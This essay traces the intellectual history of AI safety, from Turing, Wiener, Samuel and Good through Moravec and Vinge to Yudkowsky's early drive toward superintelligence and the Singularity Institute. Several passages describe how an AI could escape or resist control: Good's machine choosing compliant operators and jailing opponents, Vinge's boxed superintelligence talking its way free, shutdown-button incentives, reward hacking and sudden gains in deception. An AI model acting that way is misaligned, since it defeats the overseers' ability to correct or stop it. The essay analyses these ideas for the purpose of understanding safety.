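# From assuming AI would turn out well to studying AI safety: how attitudes changed, and what changed them

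## What it means to assume that advanced AI will go well

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The field is much younger than AI. Computer scientists were writing about thinking machines by 1950, but *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes most thought about the dangers before the turn of the millennium as speculation. The early research institutes it describes date from 2000 and after. Today AI companies, universities and governments fund safety research.

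Many of the people who first thought about advanced AI started out assuming it would turn out well for people without research aimed specifically at making it safe. A good number of them later gave up that assumption. The obvious explanation is that they met discouraging findings, meaning arguments, formal results, observed behaviour or incidents that counted against the assumption or against some proposed way of making AI safe. Another explanation is that they started to worry simply because AI became more powerful. To tell these explanations apart, we need some vocabulary and a clearer idea of what the optimists believed.

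### The basic terms

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from goals their makers did not intend. For example, a team might test whether a chatbot will give out instructions for making a dangerous chemical. People disagree about how much the field covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that it should include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, such as work on biased software, privacy and misinformation. The paper contrasts this with a narrower usage, common among researchers in the field, in which AI safety is mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause. The definition above falls between the two, because it is limited to serious harm but not to future catastrophes. The choice of definition matters when counting how many people stopped assuming AI would turn out well, because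 a computer scientist may spend a career on biased hiring software without ever doubting that a machine far smarter than her would be friendly.

An AI system is aligned if it behaves as its makers or users intend, and the research that aims at this is also called alignment. An assistant that earns high approval ratings by fooling its users is misaligned, even if its makers measured only approval ratings. Burden et al. add that alignment is always with somebody, whether a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A system perfectly aligned with a fraudster would therefore still do harm.

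A superintelligence is an intellect much more capable than the best human minds in practically every field, so a program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats every human. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses humans in every intellectual activity. He described how such a machine would be able to design better machines and so would set off rapid, repeated improvement, a process known as an intelligence explosion. For example, an intelligence explosion would be starting if a program took a year to write a better successor, and that successor needed only a month to write the next.

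In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. His example is a brilliant machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

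An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with other goals. A machine built to calculate the digits of pi will get further if it stays switched on and acquires more computers, though it doesn't value either for its own sake. Bostrom argues that survival, keeping one's present aims, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources are useful for almost any final goal. Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could be indifferent to people. If Bostrom is also right about instrumental goals, it might still take what people need or stop them from interfering, without any malice, because doing so would help it achieve its own goals.

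### Four beliefs behind one attitude

"Early optimism" about AI loosely refers to at least four beliefs. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a catalogue of objections to worrying about AI, includes versions of all four. Yampolskiy is firmly opposed to the sceptics and his replies are often brisk, so the catalogue is more useful for finding their objections than for judging them.

One form of this assumption is the benevolence belief, that a sufficiently intelligent machine will discover what is right and act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known advocates of AI safety, held a version of it as a young man. Some people infer it from history, reasoning that humans became less violent and more inclusive as they advanced and that machines should continue the trend. Others draw on Immanuel Kant, who thought that a fully rational being would also be moral. David Hume, by contrast,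 held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. A 2015 essay on Oxford University Press's blog applies Hume's view to machines: superintelligence might grow out of programs for making paperclips, fighting wars, playing the stock market or comforting lonely people, and it would be odd if they all ended up with the same goals.

Bostrom's own argument does not depend on Hume being right. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is moved to obey them, a machine could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to understand them. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, they argue, while the claim that superintelligent machines are coming concerns general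 intelligence, so the two do not combine into a valid argument. The objection is fair against the textbook form of the argument, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Skill at planning may be all that a machine needs to escape control, and Müller and Cannon accept that a badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

A stronger criticism is that the thesis proves little. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts it as a reason to stop assuming that AI will necessarily behave morally, but objects that people then go from "hostile AI is possible" to "hostile AI is likely". Burden et al. report a related point from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most conceivable aeroplanes have at least one window open, but nobody concludes that real aeroplanes will fly that way, because engineers choose the design. So the orthogonality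 thesis shows that AI isn't certain to be benevolent, but the probability of a bad outcome depends on how people build it.

The obedience belief is that a machine does only what people tell it to do. Its classic statement is Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century, "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." But doing what people say is not always doing what they mean, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold. Even a modest order may be a problem if the machine maximises its chance of success. Bostrom imagines such a machine told to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can always use more resources to check the count, and then to check the check, so it never has a reason to stop unless something else is worth more to it.

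A modern form of the belief that AI will be obedient concerns motives. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that evolution gave humans their desire for resources and influence, and that nobody has reason to build such drives into a machine. The argument about instrumental goals is a direct reply because, if it is correct, these drives appear without anyone building them in. But LeCun also says that engineers would have to be extremely careless to leave out obvious safeguards, and the argument about instrumental goals does not address that claim.

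One reason people assume that advanced AI will go well is the belief that engineers will fix problems as they arise. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum essay, LeCun expects AI to become safe as cars and aeroplanes did, by "iterative refinement". In the session summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he goes a little further and predicts systems with built-in guardrails that are "safe by construction". Yampolskiy responds to a blunter version of the belief, that ordinary AI research will solve the problem as a by-product, by pointing out that nobody has ever completely solved computer security. This is a weak objection, because aeroplanes are not completely safe either and people still fly in them. The disagreement depends on whether AI failures will appear early, do limited damage, and leave engineers able to step in. Burden et al. think gradual progress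 would probably give developers time to notice misbehaviour in moderately capable systems. They add that the ability to deceive might improve suddenly even if everything else improves slowly, in which case the warning signs could disappear just when engineers needed them.

There is also no sharp line between the repair belief and safety research. A company director who trusts engineers to fix problems, and therefore hires a team to find and fix them, no longer relies on the default assumption, though she may be just as optimistic as before.

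Another belief is that advanced AI is too far off to matter. This is a form of indifference, although it often appears in lists of optimistic views. It contains no prediction about how things will turn out, so someone who thinks a superintelligence would be a disaster can still hold it if they expect the disaster to be three hundred years away. Yampolskiy replies that making AI safe may take even longer than making it powerful. That is a reason to start early, but only for people who think useful work is possible so far ahead.

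The same people often hold several of these beliefs, so they are easy to treat as one. LeCun, for example, has compared worrying about superhuman AI now to worrying about turbojets in 1920, which is a claim about timing. He then went straight on to argue that AI can be made safe through iterative refinement, which is a claim about method. Either claim could be true without the other. According to the Digital Watch summary, he thinks human-level AI is possible within five to ten years and still expects engineering to make it safe.

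Evidence against one belief can therefore leave a person's conduct unchanged, because she can fall back on another. Someone who reads Bostrom and stops believing that advanced AI will be benevolent can still believe that it will follow orders, even without a conscience. If she then sees a system exploit a loophole in its orders, she can assume that such loopholes can be closed. A system that hides its faults or resists correction would count against that belief too, but she can still reply that anything capable of real damage is a century away, and so give up three beliefs without doing anything about safety.

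A newer kind of optimism fits none of the four exactly. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind current chatbots. These models learn to continue human text, which is full of human values. A model will almost certainly complete "Killing innocent people is" with a condemnation, because that is how people write. On this view, the model doesn't need to discover morality, since it learns morality from the text along with everything else. Heylighen also rejects the argument about instrumental goals, because a machine that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider obstacles such as termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and no computer could list them all.

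Neither point settles the matter. An agent can identify the off switch without a complete list of obstacles. And developers do not rely only on text prediction to make these systems. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe, they also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its outputs score. Heylighen himself warns that strong pressure to maximise a single measure encourages systems to look for loopholes. His case is therefore strongest for a model that only predicts text, and weaker the more developers train the model to maximise a score. He also does not fully endorse the default assumption, because he thinks getting models to apply the values they have learned is a real problem.

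### Four kinds of discouraging finding

Findings differ in what they can show, and so in whom they should persuade. An argument such as the orthogonality thesis can show, without testing any machine, that a belief does not follow from the reasons people give for it. But anyone who doubts a premise can dismiss the argument, which is especially easy when it is about machines that do not exist.

A formal result is a proof about a mathematical model of an AI system. The standard example concerns corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let its makers correct it or shut it down. Burden et al. summarise work by Nate Soares and colleagues on a machine that has a shutdown button and maximises a numerical score, called its utility. If shutdown scores too low, the machine resists it. If shutdown scores too high, the machine has an incentive to make its overseers press the button. If the designers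 balance the scores so that the machine is indifferent to shutdown, it has an incentive to take large risks. The proof is harder to dispute than an ordinary argument, but it applies only to machines that fit the model. Humans do not obviously maximise any such score, and it is an open question whether advanced AI systems must.

Observed behaviour is what a real system does in training or in a test. The most familiar case is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure its makers chose without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Teaching to the test is the same problem in schools. Such an observation shows that a failure happens, which no argument can do, but a sceptic may object that the test was artificial, or that the system was too weak for its failures to be much evidence about a stronger one.

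An incident happens outside the test, to people who did not agree to take part. For example, an AI system might break into another company's computers. Nobody can dismiss an incident as hypothetical, but people can still call it ordinary carelessness, and someone who holds the repair belief may conclude only that better security is needed.

### How to tell whether a finding changed a mind

The reasons people give years later for changing their minds are often tidier than what happened. Three tests help establish whether a finding changed someone's mind. The finding must have come before the change. The person must have cited it in a record from the time, such as a letter, a blog post or meeting minutes. The person must also have acted differently afterwards, for instance by taking up safety research, funding it, or halting a project.

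Requiring the finding to come before the change of view excludes findings that only confirmed what somebody already believed. Requiring a record from the time guards against faulty memory and the wish to have been persuaded by good evidence. Requiring action helps because it is easy to express concern without acting on it. A researcher who reads a proof in March, writes in April that it has overturned her plans, and moves to a safety institute in the summer meets all three requirements. If she first mentions the proof in a memoir twenty years later, she meets at most two, because she left no record from the time.

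Passing this test doesn't establish that the proof changed a researcher's mind, since the researcher may have read it only because the subject had become fashionable. Failing the test doesn't rule out that it did, because many people never write down why they changed course. The direction of the change also matters. A finding that rules out one proposal for safe AI may lead its inventor to look for another, or may persuade them that the problem has no solution. Only a change in which someone stops assuming that AI will go well bears directly on how AI safety gained its researchers.

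### Growing capability as the rival explanation

The main alternative explanation is that progress in AI made the subject urgent, whatever anyone had found out about the dangers. Burden et al. give this some support. From 2012, neural networks, an old technique, began to succeed at recognising images, playing Atari games and beating a champion at Go. According to a chart they reproduce, the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, then every 5.7 months until around 2015, and roughly every ten months after that. They write that this progress, together with the attention Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* attracted, drew talent and money into the field. They add that better forecasts of AI progress showed that the problem was probably urgent.

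Growing capability weakens the belief that advanced AI is far away, but it gives nobody a reason to think that a machine will lack a conscience, misread its orders or resist repair. Someone persuaded by capability alone should therefore say something like "this is coming sooner than I thought", while someone persuaded by a finding should be able to say what would go wrong. Records from the time sometimes show this difference.

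It is often hard to tell whether attitudes changed because AI became more capable or because it behaved in discouraging ways. Burden et al. note that deep learning, the method behind the advances in capability, also gave safety researchers a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like and so encouraged experiments. The systems that made the subject urgent also produced much of the discouraging behaviour, often within the same few years. Arguments published decades before any capable system existed offer a cleaner comparison. If those arguments persuaded few people until the machines improved, and then persuaded many without any change in their content, growing capability was probably the main cause.

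## Wiener, Good and the warnings of 1951 to 1998

Mathematicians and computer pioneers warned publicly about advanced AI from 1951 onwards, but for about fifty years nobody built a research field on their warnings. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2012), collected many of these warnings in a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The historical summary in *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, goes from Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good in the 1950s and 1960s straight to work published in 2001 and later. The people who gave the early warnings had only arguments and could not point to a dangerous machine.

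### Turing on the radio

Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave his warning in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a general audience on the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He expected machines to overtake human thinking soon after they began to think. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He compared this to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which a society destroys its machines for fear that they will replace people.

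It is unclear how seriously Turing meant this. Oxford University Press's *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* treats the remarks as mockery, since *Erewhon* is a satire and Turing also joked that the pig or the rat might supersede us. It adds that he called the prospect "remote". But according to *Mocking AI Panic*, he also called it "not astronomically remote" and thought it would almost certainly happen within a thousand years, if it happened at all. *Irony with a Point* takes a middle position, that Turing was concerned with people's feelings about the project, and especially with intellectuals who feared for their jobs.

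Turing's reasoning stands despite the jokes, but part of the danger he described was to human pride. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another passage from 1951, in which Turing supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, and said that our species would feel humbled even so. He proposed no safeguards, so even a listener who believed him would not have known what to do next.

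### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked a version of the obedience belief. Many people assumed that nothing could come out of a machine that nobody had put into it, and they concluded that its makers could always step in and correct it. His argument against them has four premises:

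1. A machine that learns can go beyond the limits of its designers, who therefore cannot always foresee how it will do its task.
2. It may act so fast that they understand what it did only after it has finished.
3. The power to stop a machine is useless to someone who does not know when to use it.
4. The purpose people give a machine may be a poor copy of the purpose they actually have.

Wiener concluded that before starting such a machine, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

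For the third premise, Wiener compared the operator to a patient whose muscles work perfectly but who cannot stand, because a nerve disease stops him from receiving signals about the position of his legs. For the fourth, he relied mostly on folklore, such as the sorcerer's apprentice whose enchanted broom fetches water until it nearly drowns him. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The most serious example was a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country.

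None of these machines wants anything of its own. Wiener obscured this when he compared intelligent machines to slaves and said that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. The comparison suggests that the machines would rebel, but his four premises don't require a rebellion.

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, replied in *Science* that September. He had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts), and Wiener had used IBM's checkers machines as evidence. The excerpt in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* contains the core of his argument:

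1. A machine has no will.
2. It cannot do anything until somebody has instructed it how to proceed.
3. Any intention it appears to have is therefore the programmer's, or a subsidiary intention that follows from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He thought anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or regard the human will as an illusion too.

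His own program is a good test of this. Wiener described how learning machines of this type work. The machine scores each possible move by adding up several weighted factors, such as the pieces gained or lost and how freely the remaining pieces can move. It then reviews the games it has played, looks for the weights that best match the winning ones, and uses those in later games. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of play and training, a checkers machine could clearly beat the person who had programmed it.

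Samuel had put in the factors and the method of adjusting the weights, but not the weights that beat him. He was right if "put in" means only that the program and its past games determined the result, but that is true of any program, including a disastrous one. His argument is reassuring only if "put in" means that the programmer knew or intended what would come out, and his checkers player showed that this was false.

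Samuel also concedes more in his third premise than he seems to have noticed. He allows for subsidiary intentions that follow from the programmer's, which later writers call instrumental goals. If the owner of the bottle factory intends maximum productivity, keeping the line supplied with glass is a subsidiary intention, and for a sufficiently capable machine, so is preventing anyone from stopping the line. Wiener's conclusion therefore still holds even if Samuel was right that machines have no will.

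Samuel had the better case about how much his checkers program proved. Wiener wrote that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers, but losing a board game to a machine is only a minor loss of control. Samuel could stop the program whenever he liked, and it did nothing except play checkers. The program was good evidence for Wiener's first premise but almost none for the other three.

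The exchange did not change Samuel's mind. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described AI as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1981 he drafted comments on one of Wiener's older papers for a mathematician at Pittsburgh. In these drafts, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called his fears largely unjustified. But he also wrote that nobody could have foreseen how much faster, cheaper and more complex computers would become. He still held his 1960 view after building a program that outplayed him and watching two decades of rapid progress.

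Wiener is more likely to have changed his mind. In the older paper, from 1952, he wrote that machines were dangerous only as embodiments of human stupidity, and that the machine age could be one of the great periods of human prosperity. By 1960 he was warning that people might lose control, and he cited learning machines as a reason. The learning machines came before the warning, and the evidence was written at the time. He also acted on his new view, at least as a writer and lecturer. But the checkers player was both an advance in capability and a discouraging finding, so we can't tell from his case which of the two changed his mind. Samuel attributed Wiener's calm in 1952 to his belief that computers would always be severely limited, which favours the capability explanation. Wiener also had some worries earlier. Time's *Come the Revolution*, published about three years after his book *Cybernetics*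 (1948), refers to his "standard warning" to businessmen that automatic factories might arrive too quickly.

### Good's changing advice

Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War, and he wrote about very intelligent machines repeatedly over almost forty years. People remember him for the idea of an intelligence explosion. His texts express mixed views about such machines, though people often count him as an optimist.

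In a 1959 passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces, Good already described an intelligence explosion, after which nobody would need to work. The result might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. So even this early, Good did not assume that AI would turn out well. In a 1962 paper, quoted on a Roanoke College course page, he suggested that such machines could give useful political and economic advice, and that they would need to, because their existence would cause so many problems.

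Good's best-known paper, from 1965, begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." It calls this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. According to Gizmodo, writers who quote the paper almost always leave out both the opening sentence and the proviso. The proviso makes the promise depend on a condition that Good didn't explain how to meet. He relied on the machine to explain how to control it, but people could trust the explanation only if the machine were already docile.

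By 1970 Good was more worried about control. Some people had suggested switching the machine off if it tried to take over. Good replied that the machine could recommend well-paid older men as its operators, who would have no fear of losing their jobs and no wish to switch it off. It could later replace them with robots, and have its opponents ridiculed and eventually imprisoned or executed. Wiener had described a different problem, that the operator would not know when to press the switch. Good concluded that people had to watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians.

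He also argued that even if such a machine was unlikely to arrive soon, its effects would be so large that it was not too early to prepare. He wanted an association to study the question and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. According to pedrochaves's *History of AI Risk Thought*, this did not happen.

In the same paper, Good made a strange calculation about human extinction. If machines took over and were not conscious, he wrote, their society would be pointless, because nobody would be there to take an interest in it. He gave such a world a value of zero. But he thought that many human societies had a value below zero, because most people in them had lived in misery, so he preferred the empty world to those societies.

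In 1982 Good suggested that, since philosophers had failed to settle the main questions of ethics in 2,500 years, perhaps people should build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it. Like his proviso of 1965, this assumes much of the safety it is meant to help achieve, because a machine that answers ethical questions honestly and lets people decide what to do with the answers already has most of the properties that the safeguards were supposed to provide.

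### "Extinction" for "survival"

In 1998 Good apparently took back the opening sentence of his 1965 paper. New Statesman (2023) quotes an autobiographical note, written in the third person, in which he "now suspects" that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". In the note he also says that we cannot prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition, and that he thinks we are lemmings.

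The remark reached the public through *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's 2013 book on the dangers of AI, which the Roanoke page credits as its source. The longest version is on *Existential risk from AI*, a web page that copies its text from elsewhere. That version adds that the 1965 sentence belonged to the Cold War, and that Good expected "Man" to build the machine in his own image. The versions agree closely, but this does not confirm the remark, because they all copy one source. Good died in 2009 and could not comment on the book. The remark is probably genuine, since it is specific and fits what he had written about extermination in 1959. However, it rests on one author's report of one note, which is weaker evidence than the papers Good published himself.

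If the note is genuine, the change was smaller than it sounds. Good had said for decades that the machines might exterminate us, and he changed his estimate of how likely this was and his view of whether haste was wise. He gave the behaviour of governments as his reason, and mentioned neither a misbehaving machine nor a leap in capability. A writer named Cade had already published the same argument in 1966, predicting that any nation led by a superior machine would soon dominate the world, and that some nation would therefore build one. The note does not show when Good came to accept this. He was over eighty when it was written, so it is not surprising that he didn't then start a research programme.

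### Seeing the danger and going ahead

People who stopped assuming that AI would turn out well did not always turn to safety research. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, accepted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that intelligent machines threaten our existence. He wrote that even machines no cleverer than people would have enormous advantages over people in competition. But he thought we had very little choice about building them.

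His reason was that other disasters are coming anyway. Sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit the Earth or the Sun will expand. A larger and more competent culture can deal with larger threats, and larger threats are rarer, so a culture that grows fast enough has some chance of surviving forever. The mathematics is sound. A culture with a 1% chance of destruction in every century has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 centuries and no chance of surviving forever. But if growth halves the danger each century, its chance of surviving forever is about 98%.

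However, it does not follow that we should hurry. The natural disasters on Moravec's list are improbable in any one century, so spending a few decades making the machines safe would add little risk from asteroids and might greatly reduce the risk from machines. His argument is also for preserving "our culture", which might continue without any people, so readers who care mainly about human beings have less reason to accept it.

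In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued against another easy answer, which was to keep a superintelligence locked up with only limited contact with the outside world. He asked readers to imagine being held by captors who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of their time. Over some years of his own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free. Vinge's argument extends Good's point about the power switch, since in both cases the machine escapes through the people guarding it. The argument assumes that the captors act on the advice, but a machine whose advice nobody follows would be of little use to them.

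### Why no field followed

One explanation is that AI disappointed its supporters. In 1960 some of Wiener's friends expected machines to play master chess within 10 to 25 years, but no computer beat the reigning world champion in a match until 1997. Funders cut their support for AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and researchers struggling to show that their programs were useful had little reason to discuss the risk of AI taking over the world. This may well explain why Good's appeal of 1970 came to nothing. It does not explain why Wiener's article and Good's papers of 1959 to 1965 also failed to start a field, since they appeared while hopes for AI were high.

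The goal seemed distant in AI's good years as well as its bad ones, and few people change careers over a distant problem. In 1952 Turing said that it would be at least a hundred years before a machine passed his test for thinking. Good argued, reasonably, that enormous stakes justify early work even when the odds are small, but in the 1960s people already had hydrogen bombs to worry about. Distance is not the whole explanation, though. Samuel, who had built a machine that learned and so spoke with authority, objected that belief in the danger rested on a mistake about what machines are, not that dangerous machines were a long way off.

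There was also little to experiment on. A checkers program could surprise its author, but it could not deceive him or resist being switched off. Wiener ended his article by telling scientists to use their imagination to the full, and Good wanted an association, but neither posed a problem that a graduate student could solve. The lack of suitable machines explains the lack of experiments better than the lack of theory. The later proofs about machines with shutdown buttons concern mathematical agents and did not require a working robot. Some of the tools for such work were already available, since Wiener himself discussed the game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

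The public, meanwhile, was alarmed. Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* feature *Will the computer outwit man?*, opened with Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice. But most of the alarm was about other things. Akst (2013), in *Automation Anxiety*, describes a surge of fear in the 1960s that machines would destroy jobs. The fear had some basis. American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, according to Hong (2004) in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*. Hong also shows how Wiener's warning joined a broader criticism of technological society, in which writers such as Lewis Mumford feared that people were becoming parts of a machine. Mumford's remedy of disobedience and a more human kind of technology was political, and it didn't help engineers specify a purpose correctly.

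Some computer scientists also saw the problem as one of human responsibility. In the magazine feature that includes the Wiener interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a Dr. Fano compares the computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands but nobody would think of banning. If that is right, attention should go to the people who use computers rather than to the computers themselves.

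The ideas hardly changed in the meantime. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, remarks on how closely Wiener's article matched the forum's own discussions of AI risk. Muehlhauser said he had found no good ideas in the older literature that he hadn't already met elsewhere. This continuity favours growing AI capability as the explanation for the change in attitudes. However, Muehlhauser was looking for forerunners, and one commenter complained that he had cherry-picked them. AI was also a tiny profession in 1960, so even a very persuasive article would have found few readers able to work on the problem.

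The dates also fit poorly with the capability explanation. The Singularity Institute, an early organisation that studied AI risk, opened in July 2000, about twelve years before neural networks began the rapid progress that made the subject look urgent to most people.

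## Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, 1996 to 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, after four years of urging people to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. He later said that by the end of 2002 he had realised the AI he wanted to build would have killed everyone. His change of mind is unusually easy to follow because he posted his reasoning to public mailing lists while he still believed it, and in 2008 he wrote a series of blog posts about how he had gone wrong.

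At seventeen, Yudkowsky (1996) announced his first essays on a mailing list in *Sites*, which gave an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" By the Singularity he meant the technological creation of an intelligence greater than human. He took the idea from Vernor Vinge, and later recalled that a single passage in a library copy of one of Vinge's books had decided what he would do with the rest of his life. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors".

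### The argument for hurrying

Yudkowsky reconstructs his old argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of the posts of 2008, and dates it to 1997. A mailing-list post by Yudkowsky (1998) contains most of the same steps:

1. Either life has meaning or it doesn't. If it doesn't, every outcome is worth zero, so this possibility drops out of the calculation and people can act as if life has meaning.
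2. If life has meaning, the question of what it is has defeated human beings for thousands of years. A superintelligence could answer it.
3. Any mind that finds the answer must act on it, so a superintelligence would do what is right.
4. People should therefore build a superintelligence, and quickly, before some other technology destroys them.

To see how the first premise works, suppose that life has meaning with probability p, and that if it does, building a superintelligence is better than waiting by some amount V. If life has no meaning, neither choice is better. The expected advantage of building is then p × V + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V. This is positive whenever p is above zero, so the decision is the same whether p is 90% or 1%. In the 1998 post, Yudkowsky labelled the probability "Unknown" and carried on without it.

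He also argued that anyone who said a superintelligence would wipe out humanity must believe either that wiping out humanity is the right thing to do or that nothing is right. If it is right, the machine should do it, and if nothing is right, there is no reason not to build the machine.

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called it the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and said AI was the best way to get ahead of it. His target date for a machine that could improve itself beyond human level was 2010, and preferably 2005. Two months before the institute opened, Yudkowsky (2000) told a mailing list in *SITE* that the "theory of general intelligence has arrived."

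Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, was still certain that superintelligences would be ethical, but no longer certain that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms, since efficiency might require it. This was an odd version of the benevolence belief, because people could expect very little from it. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater, and said his dedication would be much the same whether the probabilities in question were 0% or 90%.

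By September 1998 Yudkowsky had stopped assuming that advanced AI would turn out well for people, but he kept trying to build it. He still believed it would turn out *right*, which mattered more to him. No evidence about the danger to humans could have changed his plans while he reasoned this way.

### Where the argument fails

The arithmetic in the first premise is correct, but it proves less than Yudkowsky had thought. In 2008 he pointed out that the cancelling works equally well if every outcome is worth 100. The calculation only requires the outcomes to be equal, so the possibility that everything is equally meaningful drops out too.

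Yudkowsky had been thinking of utility as a substance that outcomes contain, so that a meaningless universe contained none. In decision theory, utilities only represent preferences, and adding 100 to all of them doesn't change those preferences. The possibility that the universe is meaningless could be ignored in a decision only if people would then be indifferent between all outcomes, including their own deaths, but people who think the universe has no purpose usually still don't want to be killed.

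Suppose that p is 50% and that building is better than waiting by 10 if life has meaning. If life has no meaning, suppose the machine kills people who wanted to live, which by their own preferences is worse than waiting by 1,000. The expected advantage of building is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000, or −495, so people should wait.

Yudkowsky came close to noticing this in his 1998 mailing-list post. He assumed that moral questions have answers that do not depend on anyone's opinion. If the assumption was false, he wrote, he could do whatever he wanted, and he wanted to act as if it were true. But if his wishes can guide him when there is no objective morality, other people's wishes can guide them too, and most people want to stay alive.

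The third premise has a different flaw. Yudkowsky says he thought of "should" as whatever makes a mind act, so he assumed that an argument able to compel every mind would be what people mean by "right". But even if a proof drove every sufficiently intelligent mind to count grains of sand, that wouldn't make counting sand right. And if no argument compels every mind, a machine might understand what people mean by "right" and still do something else.

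His answer to objectors fails for the same reason. It covers the cases where killing everyone is right and where nothing is right, but not the case where killing everyone is wrong and the machine does it anyway.

The second premise made these flaws harder to find. If the meaning of life is too difficult for humans to understand, defining "meaning" exactly seems to have little point, and Yudkowsky writes that he never rigorously defined "meaning" or "intelligence". He was good at finding holes in other people's arguments, and he thinks he would have found the one in his own if he had wanted to.

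### What Brian Atkins would have wanted

Yudkowsky's first doubt about whether AI would turn out well came from a worry about a donor. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he founded the institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins, on 27 July 2000. Brian Atkins was funding it. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalls thinking in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless, and that Atkins was probably one of them.

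His reply was that if life is meaningless, nothing is right, so it isn't right to respect anyone's preferences either. But he saw that this did not solve the problem, even on his own premises. People who want to live whatever the truth about morality have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respects their wish. That conflict would start immediately, and it would obstruct the project even if life does have meaning, which was the case he cared about. He also thought it was wrong to take money from anyone who would regret giving it if they understood what it was for. He did not seriously consider keeping quiet, because people are poor liars and somebody might invent a reliable lie detector.

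So he started working out how to give an AI a fallback morality, in case superintelligences do not get their motives from pure logic. He did not expect this to be hard. In the 2008 account he says that his reasons for starting hardly matter, and that the work itself changed his mind. He had been able to leave the content of morality to the machine, but now he had to describe it in terms a programmer could use.

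The result was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a long technical document that described the design features a benevolent AI would need and how its psychology would probably differ from a human's. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean a machine whose goals are, and stay, beneficial to people. In his design, the machine treats what its programmers tell it about its goals as evidence about what those goals ought to be, so it has a reason to listen when they correct themselves. A machine that took its first instructions as final would have no such reason.

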